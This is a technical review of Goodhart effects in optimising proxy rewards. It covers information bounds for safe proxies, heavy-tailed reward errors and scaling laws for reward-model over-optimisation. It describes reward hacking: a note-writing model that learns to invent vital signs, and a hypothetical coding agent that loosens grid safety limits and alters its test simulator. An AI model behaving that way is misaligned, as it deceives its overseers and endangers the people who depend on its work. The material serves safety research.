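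An experiment with clinical notes produced a milder failure. One language model wrote the notes from transcripts of consultations, and a second scored how complete they were. The scorer overrated notes that contained invented vital signs, which were rare at first. The researchers had an AI system revise the scoring instructions using eight ordinary notes, then trained the first model against the revised scorer. After 128 training updates, the share of notes with three or more invented vital signs had risen from 1.6% to 19.8%. Quality, which a separate AI model judged on a scale from 0 to 1, had fallen from 0.651 to 0.563, still far from the worst point.

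### How many bits a safe proxy needs

Fixing a proxy's known errors one at a time may leave others in place. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* how much information about true utility a proxy must contain before a very capable agent can safely optimise it.

In the model, a designer fixes the proxy without knowing which outcomes the agent will be able to bring about. The agent then learns exactly what each policy leads to and chooses the one with the highest expected proxy score. True utility is between −1 and 1 and depends only on the outcome.

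Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe using two baselines. The first, *contemporary value*, is the highest expected utility of any policy chosen without information about the environment or true utility. For example, a humanoid robot with an untrained neural network would probably fall over and lie there, useless but harmless. The second, *primordial value*, is the highest expected utility from fully optimising a score that contains no such information. For example, a superintelligent robot that maximised an arbitrary function of its camera images might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable.

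The paper's concern is with cases where contemporary value is far above primordial value. It calls performance catastrophic if expected utility is below a chosen safety threshold. The threshold can be as high as contemporary value or as low as primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the utility that optimising the uninformed score produces.

A catastrophe in this sense is therefore worse than the starting point, and may be no better than the result of optimising an unrelated score. But it need not be the worst outcome. Marklund and colleagues note that an agent maximising the negative of true utility would typically do much worse than primordial value.

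One example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its proxy rewards fewer outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them. It then changes the simulator so that the tests still pass. These changes put the grid at risk of a catastrophic blackout. The designer could fix this flaw after finding it, but there may be too many possible flaws to list in advance.

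Theorem 1 gives a minimum amount of information. It assumes that the true utilities of different outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution, and that they are also independent of what the agent can bring about. The *attainability* of an outcome is the probability that a capable agent trying to produce it would succeed, averaged over possible environments. Let a be the highest attainability of any outcome, t the safety threshold, and b primordial value plus half the standard deviation just described. If optimising the proxy gives an expected utility of at least t, the proxy must contain at least

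d(t‖b) / a

bits of information about true utility, where

d(t‖b) = t log₂(t/b) + (1 − t) log₂((1 − t)/(1 − b)).

This d is the KL divergence, in bits, between a coin that lands heads with probability t and one that lands heads with probability b. A designer who conveys the proxy in a fixed-length message needs at least as many bits as the theorem requires.

Marklund and colleagues first prove a simple case. Each outcome is safe, with utility 1, with probability b, and otherwise has utility 0. Each outcome is attainable with probability a = 1/L, where L is a whole number. The same pattern arises if we randomly assign each outcome to one of L groups and then draw one group to be the attainable outcomes.

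The agent chooses the outcome with the highest proxy score in the group that was drawn. The designer fixes the proxy before the draw, so it must rank a safe outcome first in as many groups as possible. If the proxy contained no information about group i, its top-ranked outcome there would be safe with probability b. Raising this probability to v_i takes at least d(v_i‖b) bits of information about the utilities in that group. Utilities in different groups are independent, so the bits required for each of the L groups add up. The overall chance of a safe result is the average of the v_i. Since d is convex, the total for a given average is smallest when all the v_i are equal, so an average of t requires at least L × d(t‖b) bits.

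With t = 0.5 and b = 0.01, d is about 2.33 bits. The minimum then depends on attainability:

| Highest attainability | Minimum information | Size as a file | Years of human comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 2.3 million bits | 0.29 megabytes | 3.6 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 2.3 billion bits | 0.29 gigabytes | 3,600 |
| 10⁻¹² | 2.3 trillion bits | 0.29 terabytes | 3.6 million |

The last column assumes that one person makes a comparison every ten seconds for 1,800 hours a year, and that each comparison provides one bit, the most a choice between two options can provide. On these figures, the bound is no obstacle at an attainability of one in a million. At one in a billion, a company would need at least 3,600 people for a year, which is expensive but possible. At one in a trillion, new human comparisons could not provide enough information. Existing writing might provide some of it, but only as far as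 it bears on which outcomes are good.

For the coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest a much larger amount, millions or billions of terabytes. They reason that specifying a single outcome, including all the system's future prompts, data and logs, might take terabytes, and that a safe proxy would have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. But identifying a safe outcome can take far fewer bits than describing one in full. If one outcome in a hundred is safe, about seven bits are enough to pick a safe one from a list that both sides already have.

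The formula gives a similar answer. Even if b were 10⁻¹⁰⁰, d would be only about 165 bits at the same threshold. For d to be a terabyte, b would need to be about 2^(−16 trillion). For any ordinary value of b, the bound is large only when attainability is extremely low.

If a proxy contains much less information than the bound requires, optimising it is hardly better than optimising an unrelated score. For example, with b = 0.01, an attainability of one in a billion and a million bits of information, expected utility is at most about 0.014. Marklund and colleagues also prove that sufficiently weak optimisation of a suitable proxy can improve on contemporary value.

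### The assumption of independent utilities

If utilities are independent, knowing that one outcome is good doesn't help predict the utility of another, even if the two differ by a single keystroke. This assumption is unrealistic, and it greatly increases the information required.

Suppose 100 yes-or-no features describe each outcome, and an outcome is safe if ten particular features have the right values. About one outcome in a thousand is then safe. There are about 1.8 × 10¹⁶ ways to choose the ten features and their values, so 54 bits are enough to specify true utility. A proxy that matches true utility will lead to a safe outcome whenever one is attainable, however small the chance that any given outcome is attainable. If the same fraction of outcomes were safe but each outcome's utility were independent of the others, the simple version of the theorem would require about four trillion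 bits at a threshold of one-half and an attainability of one in a trillion.

Human values are surely more complicated than ten yes-or-no features. The example shows only that a safe proxy need not be long just because attainability is low. A short proxy can also omit a feature that matters. If it includes only nine of the ten, and securing the tenth makes the others harder to secure, the optimiser will sacrifice the tenth, as it did with the neglected feature on the budget line.

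Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that assuming independence rules out generalising from one outcome to another, and their Theorem 2 relaxes that assumption. They divide the outcomes into known cells. Outcomes in the same cell have the same true utility, and utilities are independent across cells. The formula for the bound is the same, except that a is now the highest attainability of any cell. A cell's attainability is the average probability that a capable agent could produce some outcome in it.

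They argue that this makes little difference because similar outcomes should be about equally attainable. In the extreme case they consider, the agent can produce either every outcome in a cell or none of them. The cell is then no more attainable than any single outcome in it, and the bound does not change.

At the opposite extreme, suppose the outcomes in a cell are attainable independently of one another, each with a probability of one in a billion. A cell of ten billion outcomes then has a 99.995% chance of containing at least one attainable outcome. With t = 0.5 and b = 0.01, the bound falls from 2.3 billion bits to 2.3 bits. Ten billion is a small number when outcomes are complete records of the future, since 34 yes-or-no details that nobody cares about produce more than that.

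Real cases are probably somewhere in between. Small details of a log file may vary almost independently, while a fuel shortage would rule out every outcome in which a power station runs at full output. The bound also depends on the most attainable cell, so a single cell that the agent can almost always reach is enough to reduce it to 2.3 bits. The status quo may be such a cell, since in the grid example an agent that does nothing leaves the operators where they were. The bound is only a minimum, so a safe proxy may still be hard to write, but in such cases the theorem gives no reason to expect the amount of information to be the obstacle.

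Both theorems also assume that true utility is independent of what the agent can bring about. This is doubtful too, because people build power grids, hospitals and legal systems partly to make good outcomes easier to achieve. If attainable outcomes are therefore better than average, optimising even a score unrelated to true utility will lead to a good outcome more often. The proofs do not cover that case, but raising b from 0.01 to 0.1 in the formula reduces the bound by about two-thirds, which suggests how much it could matter.

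## Heavy-tailed errors and what a bounded set changes

If a proxy is never wrong by more than ε, optimising it loses at most 2ε of true utility. That bound doesn't apply when errors have no upper limit, as in many statistical models. In those models, the effect of optimisation depends on how quickly the probability of an error falls as its size grows.

### Light and heavy tails

The *tail* of a distribution is the probability of a value above x, for large x. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) call a tail *heavy* if it shrinks more slowly than any exponential, so that exp(tx) × P(X > x) goes to infinity for every positive t. Other tails are *light*, including those of normal and exponential distributions. Lognormal distributions have heavy tails, and so do power laws, where P(X > x) is proportional to x^(−k).

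Suppose a value is above 10. Under a power law with k = 3, the chance that it is also above 20 is 1 in 8. Under an exponential distribution with mean 1, the chance is about 1 in 22,000, and under a standard normal distribution it is about 4 × 10^(−66).

When two independent heavy-tailed quantities have a very large sum, one of them usually accounts for nearly all of it. So if the proxy is M = G + ξ, where ξ is a heavy-tailed error, a very high score may be almost entirely error.

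### Keeping only scores above a threshold

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) uses the same kind of threshold model as Manheim and Garrabrant. The optimiser discards outcomes with a proxy score below m and leaves the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged. Most of the paper's theorems assume that G and ξ are independent under the reference distribution.

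Let G be uniform between 0 and 1. If the error is exponential with mean 0.1, selection raises mean true utility from 0.5 to 0.90 by the time the threshold reaches 1. Raising the threshold further has no effect at all. If the error instead follows a power law, with P(ξ > x) = (0.1/x)³ for x above 0.1, mean true utility is m/(2m − 1) for every threshold of 1.1 or more:

| Threshold | Share of outcomes kept | Mean true utility |
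|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 55% | 0.72 |
| 1.07 | 8% | 0.92 |
| 1.5 | 0.18% | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.04% | 0.67 |
| 10 | 1 in 850,000 | 0.53 |

To reach a threshold of 10, an outcome with G = 1 needs an error of 9, and one with G = 0 needs an error of 10. The smaller error is only 1.4 times as likely under the power law, so the outcomes that pass are close to a random sample. Under the exponential distribution it is 22,000 times as likely, so good outcomes are still much more likely to pass.

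El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the power-law case a *strong* Goodhart effect because proxy and goal become negatively correlated among the top scores. At a threshold of 2, for example, selected outcomes with G = 0 have an average score of 3, while those with G = 1 average 2.5. Even so, mean true utility never falls below its starting value.

If G is also unbounded, the result depends on the tails of both G and the error. When both are normal, mean true utility rises without limit as selection gets stronger, although the correlation between true utility and the proxy among the selected outcomes slowly falls to zero. When both follow power laws, the one with the heavier tail dominates.

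Kwa and colleagues prove a more general version. If the error is heavy-tailed in a slightly stronger sense, and its tail is sufficiently heavier than that of true utility, mean true utility returns to its starting value as the threshold rises. They call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, though it means that optimisation loses all its benefit, not that it makes the outcome worse than before. If the error's tail is lighter than every exponential and true utility has no upper limit, mean true utility grows without limit.

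The first result also settles a question that El-Mhamdi and Hoang left open. In their numerical calculations for a uniform goal with lognormal error, true utility rose, fell and rose again. Lognormal error meets the theorem's conditions, so any second rise must be temporary.

### Unlimited reward at almost no divergence

If a score has a heavy upper tail, Z(β) is infinite for every positive β, so Boltzmann weighting is undefined. The objective behind the weighting, mean score minus 1/β times the KL divergence in nats, then has no maximum. Kwa and colleagues prove that the mean score can be made arbitrarily high while the divergence is kept arbitrarily small.

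In their proof, they pick a high score t and raise the total probability of scores above t to c/t, leaving relative probabilities on each side of t unchanged. This moves about c/t of the probability up by at least t, so the mean score rises by about c or more. The divergence is at most about (c/t) × ln(1/P(X > t)). With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence tends to zero as t increases.

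Suppose P(X > x) = x^(−3) for x above 1, and we raise the probability of a score above t = 1,000,000 from 10^(−18) to c/t = 10^(−4), with c = 100. The mean score rises by about 150, but the divergence is only 0.003 nats. If the scores were exponential with mean 1, raising the mean by 100 would require a divergence of at least 95 nats.

The new policy behaves differently from the old one only about once in 10,000 answers. If true utility lies between 0 and 1, its mean can change by at most about 0.0001. The result also holds for a language model that builds its answer piece by piece, because the score depends only on the finished answer.

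The theorem shows that such policies exist, not that training would find them. Kwa and colleagues think reward and divergence would more likely rise together under a fixed penalty. They are more worried about training that holds the divergence at a fixed level, where making rare errors more extreme may raise the reward more easily than improving ordinary answers.

Best-of-n is less exposed to heavy-tailed errors. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* that, for heavy tails that shrink like exp(−x^θ) with θ below 1, its mean score grows no faster than (ln n)^(1/θ). They also trained a small language model on rewards they made heavy-tailed by raising them to the sixth, eighth or tenth power while keeping the sign. With a KL penalty, the model's score from a second, stronger reward model rose and then collapsed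 as divergence increased.

Raising rewards to a power in this way does not change the ranking of the answers, so best-of-n would choose the same ones. The collapse must therefore come from the size of the rewards. Heavy tails may not be the only cause, however, because the transformation also enlarges every reward above 1, which has much the same effect as a higher β.

### When the error depends on the outcome

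Under Boltzmann weighting, independence between the error ξ and true utility G is a very strong assumption. Since exp(βM) = exp(βG) × exp(βξ), an independent error does not change the weighted distribution of G, provided Z(β) is finite. Mean true utility then rises at the rate Var_β(G) as β increases, just as it would if the optimiser were using true utility.

Critics object that real errors are nothing like this. A smiling face is normally a sign of a happy person, but an optimiser could fill the world with lifeless imitations of smiling faces. This failure is an example of the extremal variant of Goodhart's law.

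Kwa and colleagues accept that independence seems to fail in practice, though their KL result does not need it. They replied that they wanted to show optimisation can fail even when error and utility are unrelated. They expect similar results under weaker assumptions, but warn that the obvious ways to weaken independence do not work. In their counterexample, true utility is standard normal. The error is normal with standard deviation 2 when utility is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of utility, yet mean utility stays finite as the threshold rises. If the error had this normal distribution at every level of utility, mean utility would grow without limit.

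They give the limit as 0, but it is 1, because outcomes at the top of the noisy band need the least error to pass. The position of the band matters more than how heavy the tail is. If the errors occurred only for utilities between −3 and −2, mean utility would fall from 0 to −2, so even light-tailed errors can lower mean utility substantially when they are concentrated on bad outcomes.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang's Theorem 6 describes an extreme case. The goal G is never positive, and −G is exponential with mean 1. The error has mean zero and the same variance at every level of the goal, but its tail is heavier where the goal is worse. As the threshold rises, the selected outcomes come increasingly from the levels with the heaviest tails, and their mean goal goes to minus infinity.

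The most favoured goal value falls extremely slowly as the threshold rises. The probability that an outcome with goal value g passes threshold m shrinks roughly as m^(−3 − 1/(1 + |g|)), and outcomes with that goal value have a reference density of exp(−|g|). The product of the two is largest where 1 + |g| is about √(ln m), so the most favoured goal value is only about −2.7 at a threshold of one million and about −9 at 10^43.

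Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the independence assumption and define the possible cases by what happens to the goal as the threshold rises:

| Case | Behaviour as the threshold rises |
|---|---|
| No Goodhart | The proxy stays positively correlated with the goal, and the mean goal approaches its maximum |
| Benign | The correlation tends to zero, but the mean goal still approaches its maximum |
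| Weak | The mean goal stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | The mean goal approaches its minimum |

By these definitions, the uniform goal with power-law error is only a weak case. A case is benign if the goal and error are jointly normal and the goal has the larger variance, whatever their correlation.

Majka and El-Mhamdi's strong example has an exponential goal, with a minimum of 0, and a power-law error that tends to be larger when the goal is smaller. At a high threshold m, the mean goal is about (η/m)^(b−1), where η is the smallest possible error and a larger b means a lighter tail. With η = 1 and m = 100, the mean is about 0.0001 for b = 3 and 0.00000001 for b = 5. They conclude that lighter tails make the collapse faster, but this holds only when the thresholds are equal. The share of outcomes that pass the threshold is also about (η/m)^(b−1), so if the optimiser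 keeps the top 1 in 10,000 outcomes, the mean goal is about 0.0001 for both values of b.

### Tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 sequences of random text fragments, and used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by a language model. The scores looked roughly normal, except for Starling's scores on random text, which were ambiguous.

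They also searched for text that Starling would score unusually highly. The best they found scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but the language model was extraordinarily unlikely to write it. Producing it 1% of the time would require 13.35 nats and raise the mean reward by only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny part of the possible text, so it does not rule out a more extreme error elsewhere. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but do not prove them.

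In *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026), two samples of 5,000 scores each also have upper tails close to a truncated normal curve. But such measurements can mislead. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) measured the toxicity of text from language models. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to a model's inputs seemed to make the tail much heavier, but with 30,000 prompts the difference almost vanished. The toxicity scores, which were bounded between 0 and 1, also looked heavy-tailed until Zhou converted them to log-odds.

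Even when scores are normally distributed, most of the highest-scoring answers can be wrong. In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) scored 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model. Correct answers had higher average scores, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. Suppose there are equally many correct and wrong answers, and both groups have normally distributed scores. Correct answers average 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and wrong ones average 0 with a standard deviation of 1.25. A score of 5 is then four standard deviations above both means, so equal numbers of correct and wrong answers score above 5. Above any higher cut-off, wrong answers outnumber correct ones.

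*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that strong Goodhart effects are a plausible default for general-purpose AI because nobody can measure the tail of the error, and that avoiding them requires the error to have a thinner tail than the goal. The examples above contradict this second claim. Exponential error has a heavier tail than a uniform goal but left mean utility at 0.90, while normal errors did harm when they were concentrated on bad outcomes. Not knowing the tail is a reason for caution, but it does not show which case is more likely.

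### What a bounded set changes

A continuous score on a compact set is bounded, so it cannot have a heavy tail in the strict sense. Z(β) is finite for every β, all averages exist, and the loss of true utility is bounded. A policy within D nats of the reference can raise the mean score by at most √(D/2) times the range of scores, so a tiny divergence cannot produce unlimited reward.

These limits may be too loose to matter. If the scores in the power-law example had a ceiling of 10 million, the same 0.003 nats would still raise the mean by about 150. Kwa and colleagues therefore call a bounded score effectively heavy-tailed if it takes large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) uses the term differently, for scores between 0 and 1, to mean that many answers score close to 1.

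If true utility G and error ξ are bounded and independent, every level of error can occur at every level of true utility. The proxy optimum then has both the largest error and the highest true utility, so it is also the best outcome. On a bounded set, the proxy optimum can therefore be bad only if error and utility are dependent.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated such a case with a system that recommends content to a user. The proxy underestimated how strongly past recommendations would shape the user's preferences. Across 100,000 versions of the system, proxy scores and true scores had a correlation of 0.8, and the highest true score was 56,539. The version with the highest proxy score, 61,099, had a true score of only 986.

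### One outlier among a million sentences

Suppose a language model is equally likely to write any of a million ordinary sentences or one piece of gibberish. The ordinary sentences have proxy scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and the true utility of each equals its score. The gibberish has a proxy score of 100,000 and a true utility of 0.

Keeping only scores above 99 leaves about 10,000 ordinary sentences and the gibberish. The gibberish then appears about once in 10,000 draws, and mean true utility is about 99.5. Boltzmann weighting behaves very differently:

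| β | Probability of the gibberish | Mean score of the ordinary sentences |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 50.00 |
| 0.00010 | 2.1% | 50.08 |
| 0.00014 | 54% | 50.12 |
| 0.00020 | 99.8% | 50.17 |

The gibberish has half the probability when β is about ln(1,000,000)/100,000, or 0.00014. At that value, the best ordinary sentence is only 1.4% more likely than the worst. Raising the mean score of the ordinary sentences to 99.5 would require a β of about 2, which is roughly 14,000 times higher. No value of β can therefore select good sentences without also selecting the gibberish.

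Thresholding and Boltzmann weighting give different results even with the same amount of optimisation. The threshold of 99 produces a KL divergence of 4.6 nats, and Boltzmann weighting with the same divergence gives the gibberish 38% of the probability. A threshold treats the gibberish like any other sentence above 99, however high its score, whereas Boltzmann weighting multiplies its probability by the exponential of that score.

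Methods that use only ranks can still fail when optimisation is strong enough. A threshold just above 100 leaves only the gibberish, and best-of-n selects it 63% of the time when n is one million.

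## Over-optimisation of learned rewards

Researchers have tested proxy optimisation most thoroughly on language models, where an outcome is one complete answer, the reference distribution is the untuned model, and the proxy is a reward model. Each question has its own finite set of possible answers and its own answer that the reward model scores highest.

A language model normally gives some probability to every permitted string of text, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* points out, although most strings are too unlikely to appear in practice. In the limit, Boltzmann weighting would therefore concentrate probability on the highest-scoring string, sensible or not. That limit may be very far away. If the best-scoring answer has 100 text fragments and the untuned model gives each a probability of 1 in 20, reaching it takes 100 × ln 20, or about 300 nats, whereas the main experiments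 on over-optimisation cover about 10.

### Where training departs from the ideal

In reinforcement learning, developers sample answers from the model, score them, and adjust the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. In the simplest version, each answer x has an adjustable number called a logit, and its probability π(x) is proportional to the exponential of that number. Under Boltzmann weighting, the logit changes at the rate M(x) − E[M], where M(x) is the answer's score and E[M] is the average score. Under policy gradient, the usual training rule, the rate is π(x) × (M(x) − E[M]), so for a given score, the logits of more common answers change faster.

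Suppose the best answer has a reward of 1 and a probability of 0.1, the second-best has a reward of 0.9 and a probability of 0.2, and all the others have a reward of 0. The mean reward is 0.28. Boltzmann weighting raises the logits of the top two answers at rates of 0.72 and 0.62 respectively, so the ratio of the best answer's probability to the second-best's increases. Policy gradient raises them at rates of 0.072 and 0.124, so that ratio decreases.

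*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) proves that this effect can be extreme. In its example, a lower-reward answer starts out twice as likely as the highest-reward one, and about 1/ε other answers get zero reward. Expected reward keeps rising while the probability of the highest-reward answer falls to the order of exp(−1/(4√ε)), which is about 10⁻¹¹ when ε is 0.0001. Real training can therefore stay far from the proxy optimum for a very long time, which is good if that optimum is a bad answer.

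Training can also concentrate probability where the ideal weighting would spread it, so a model that repeats one answer is not proof of a faulty proxy. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies a reward of 1 for every valid sequence and 0 for the rest. The ideal weighting would tend to the reference distribution restricted to valid sequences. But a policy in which each symbol depended only on the previous one favoured three valid sequences at moderate pressure and only one at high pressure. A more flexible policy could represent the ideal distribution exactly, but it still collapsed when training began at high pressure. The collapse was much smaller when training started from a solution found at moderate pressure. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes lost variety to maximising expected reward itself.

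Two further differences are practical. Training cannot reinforce an answer it never samples, so it may miss rare answers with very high scores. Many training runs also have no KL penalty and therefore no β. The optimisation pressure then depends on the number of training steps, and researchers measure how far training has gone by the KL divergence from the untuned model.

### The divergence of best-of-n

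Best-of-n leaves the model itself unchanged, which makes its divergence easier to calculate. Let u be an answer's rank by proxy score, as a fraction between 0 and 1. Before selection, u is uniform. The highest of n ranks has density n u^(n−1), so the KL divergence is the average of ln(n u^(n−1)) under that density. The average of ln u is −1/n, which gives

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

This is 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and 10.0 nats for n = 60,000.

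*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the formula is only an upper bound. The formula assumes that no two answers share a rank, but the same answer can be drawn twice from a finite set. With two equally likely answers, the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n is. In the earlier example with outcomes A, B and C, the true divergence at n = 100 is 2.61 nats, while the formula gives 3.62. At n = 10,000, the true divergence has levelled off at 4.61 nats, while the formula gives 8.21.

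The error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the highest probability of any single answer. For n = 60,000, this guarantees an error of at most 0.1 nats only if every answer has a probability below about 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹. Long essays may well meet that condition, but one-word answers do not.

### The founding experiment

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements of how true quality changes as optimisation continues. Asking people to judge enough answers would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. Its score, the *gold reward*, stands in for true utility. They generated 100,000 comparisons between pairs of answers, always labelling the one with the higher gold reward as preferred. They kept 10% of the comparisons for testing and trained proxy reward models with between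 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning without a KL penalty.

Gold reward rose at first and later fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, and gold reward measured from its starting value, these curves fitted well:

- Best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b d)
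- Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b ln d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy and the method. The first curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting value at d = a/b, where the KL divergence is four times that at the peak. The second returns to its starting value at about 7.4 (e²) times the KL divergence at its peak. OpenAI reported in a post on the mathematics of best-of-n that reinforcement learning on tasks such as summarisation typically reached a KL divergence of about 10 nats before true quality began to fall. If the second curve still held at larger divergences, all the gains would be gone by about 74 nats.

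Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula is less reliable near the start, where it implies an infinite slope. Neither formula can hold indefinitely, because both fall without limit, while a finite set of answers has a lowest gold reward. They therefore describe only part of the decline and can't be used to predict where it ends.

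Larger reward models did better. For best-of-n, both constants changed smoothly with the size of the proxy. For reinforcement learning, b shrank as the proxy grew while a stayed about the same, so gold reward peaked later and higher. More data also helped, though the pattern was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than guessing. Using four times as many comparisons improved gold reward substantially, while training four times on the same comparisons did not improve it.

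A larger language model with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold reward than the smaller model and gained less from optimisation. Its gold reward peaked at nearly the same divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was also nearly the same. Gao and colleagues had expected the larger model to exploit the proxy faster. However, they compared only two model sizes.

Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same change in reward. A model can drift in ways that add to the divergence without affecting the proxy or gold reward, so the same divergence doesn't imply the same amount of optimisation in both methods. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

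Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold reward mainly to the extremal variant of Goodhart's law. For example, a reward model may learn from ordinary answers that longer is better, and go on rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Independent, normally distributed noise in the proxy cannot explain the fall, because gold reward would then keep rising with the proxy score.

The same pattern appears in *direct alignment* methods, which train a language model on comparisons between answers without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the tuned model's answers to those in the dataset. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence.

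### How much improvement the data can support

Gao and colleagues did not find a clear law for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They conclude that the achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as √min(ln M, K), where M is the number of comparisons, not the proxy, and K is the largest KL divergence allowed.

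Their model has a large collection of answers whose gold rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each question makes a random fraction p of the answers relevant. Whoever chooses the pairs to compare knows neither the rewards nor the question that will come up. Under these assumptions, no method can beat the average gold reward by more than

σ √(2 min(K, ln(1 + 2pM))).

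The proof combines two upper bounds on the gain. By the trade-off behind Boltzmann weighting, with gold reward as the score, the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for any positive t, which equals σ√(2K) when t = √(2K)/σ. The second bound comes from the data, because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given question. Choosing any other answer brings no gain on average, since the comparisons contain no information about it. The highest of N independent normal draws exceeds their mean by at most σ√(2 ln N) on average.

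For example, with 300,000 comparisons and p = 0.01, ln(1 + 2pM) is about 8.7. Increasing the KL budget beyond 8.7 nats then leaves the bound at about 4.2σ.

Aouad and colleagues also show that one method comes close to this limit. It picks about √(2M) answers and uses the M comparisons to compare every pair, which reveals their full ranking. When the budget and the amount of relevant data are both large, the gain is within a factor of about √2 of the limit. The same rate holds when the comparisons are noisy.

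They recommend letting K grow in line with ln(pM), and warn that a larger budget risks over-optimisation. But their proof does not show gold reward falling. Their proxy is each answer's expected gold reward given the comparisons, so the mean proxy score always equals the mean gold reward. More optimisation may bring no further gain, but it does no harm on average. For gold reward to fall, the proxy must have systematic errors, as trained networks often do. Their model also assumes that the rewards of different answers are independent, as did the first theorem on the information a safe proxy needs. Real reward models generalise from one answer to similar ones, which their model represents only loosely, through p.

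Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They sampled 600 answers to each of 1,000 questions and paired them off, which gave up to 300,000 comparisons. Smaller datasets used fewer questions but kept 300 comparisons for each. They then measured gold reward on 128 new questions, with 8,192 sampled answers to each.

For each dataset, they found the level of optimisation with the highest gold reward, then fitted a straight line to these peaks as a function of √ln M. The table gives R², the share of the variation that the line explains. Where the labels were noisy, about a third of them differed from the gold model's preference.

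| Proxy size | Labels | R², best-of-n | R², Boltzmann weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Exact | 0.992 | 0.991 |
| 0.6 billion | Noisy | 0.951 | 0.947 |
| 1.7 billion | Exact | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| 1.7 billion | Noisy | 0.963 | 0.953 |
| 4 billion | Exact | 0.972 | 0.970 |

These fits rule out rapid growth. For the smallest proxy with exact labels and Boltzmann weighting, R² was only 0.795 for a line in √M and 0.564 for a line in M. The evidence for √ln M over ln M is weaker. A line in ln M had an R² of 0.988 in the same case, and with noisy labels it fit slightly better than √ln M. However, statistical tests favoured √ln M for the two larger proxies with exact labels.

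Either way, more data brings slow improvement. On the fitted line, repeating the gain from going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would take about 1.2 billion comparisons.

### Exact weighting on 8,192 answers

The Boltzmann-weighting test is unusually close to the theory because it involves no training of the language model. It uses the finite model described earlier, with real answers and a learned proxy. For each question, Aouad and colleagues gave the 8,192 sampled answers equal reference probability and applied the weighting to them directly, so they could calculate the mean gold reward and the KL divergence exactly for each set of answers.

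As β grows, the gold reward on each question therefore tends to the gold score of the sampled answer with the highest proxy score. The divergence cannot exceed ln 8,192, or 9.01 nats. Best-of-8,192 on the same sample picks the same answer, although the two methods reach it by different paths.

The highest gold reward across all values of β grew with the number of comparisons almost as it did under best-of-n. Since the fits use these peaks, they measure how high gold reward rises at the best β, not how far it falls at larger ones. The theory allows either a fall or a plateau. If gold reward and the proxy's error were independent and normal with equal variance, gold reward would level off at about 2.7 standard deviations above average, while the best of the 8,192 answers would be at about 3.8. Gold reward would fall only if the answers the proxy scored highest had unusually large errors.

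In *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) found that answer quality declined at large n when best-of-n used a weak reward model. They sampled answers from a language model with 1 billion parameters, selected among them with either a strong or a weak reward model, and used another language model to judge quality.

Sampling also leaves out the rarest answers. An answer with a probability of one in a million has less than a 1% chance of being among the 8,192 samples. Even the result at infinite β is therefore only the limit for a reference distribution without its rarest answers, and it doesn't establish whether the reward model's highest-scoring string is gibberish.

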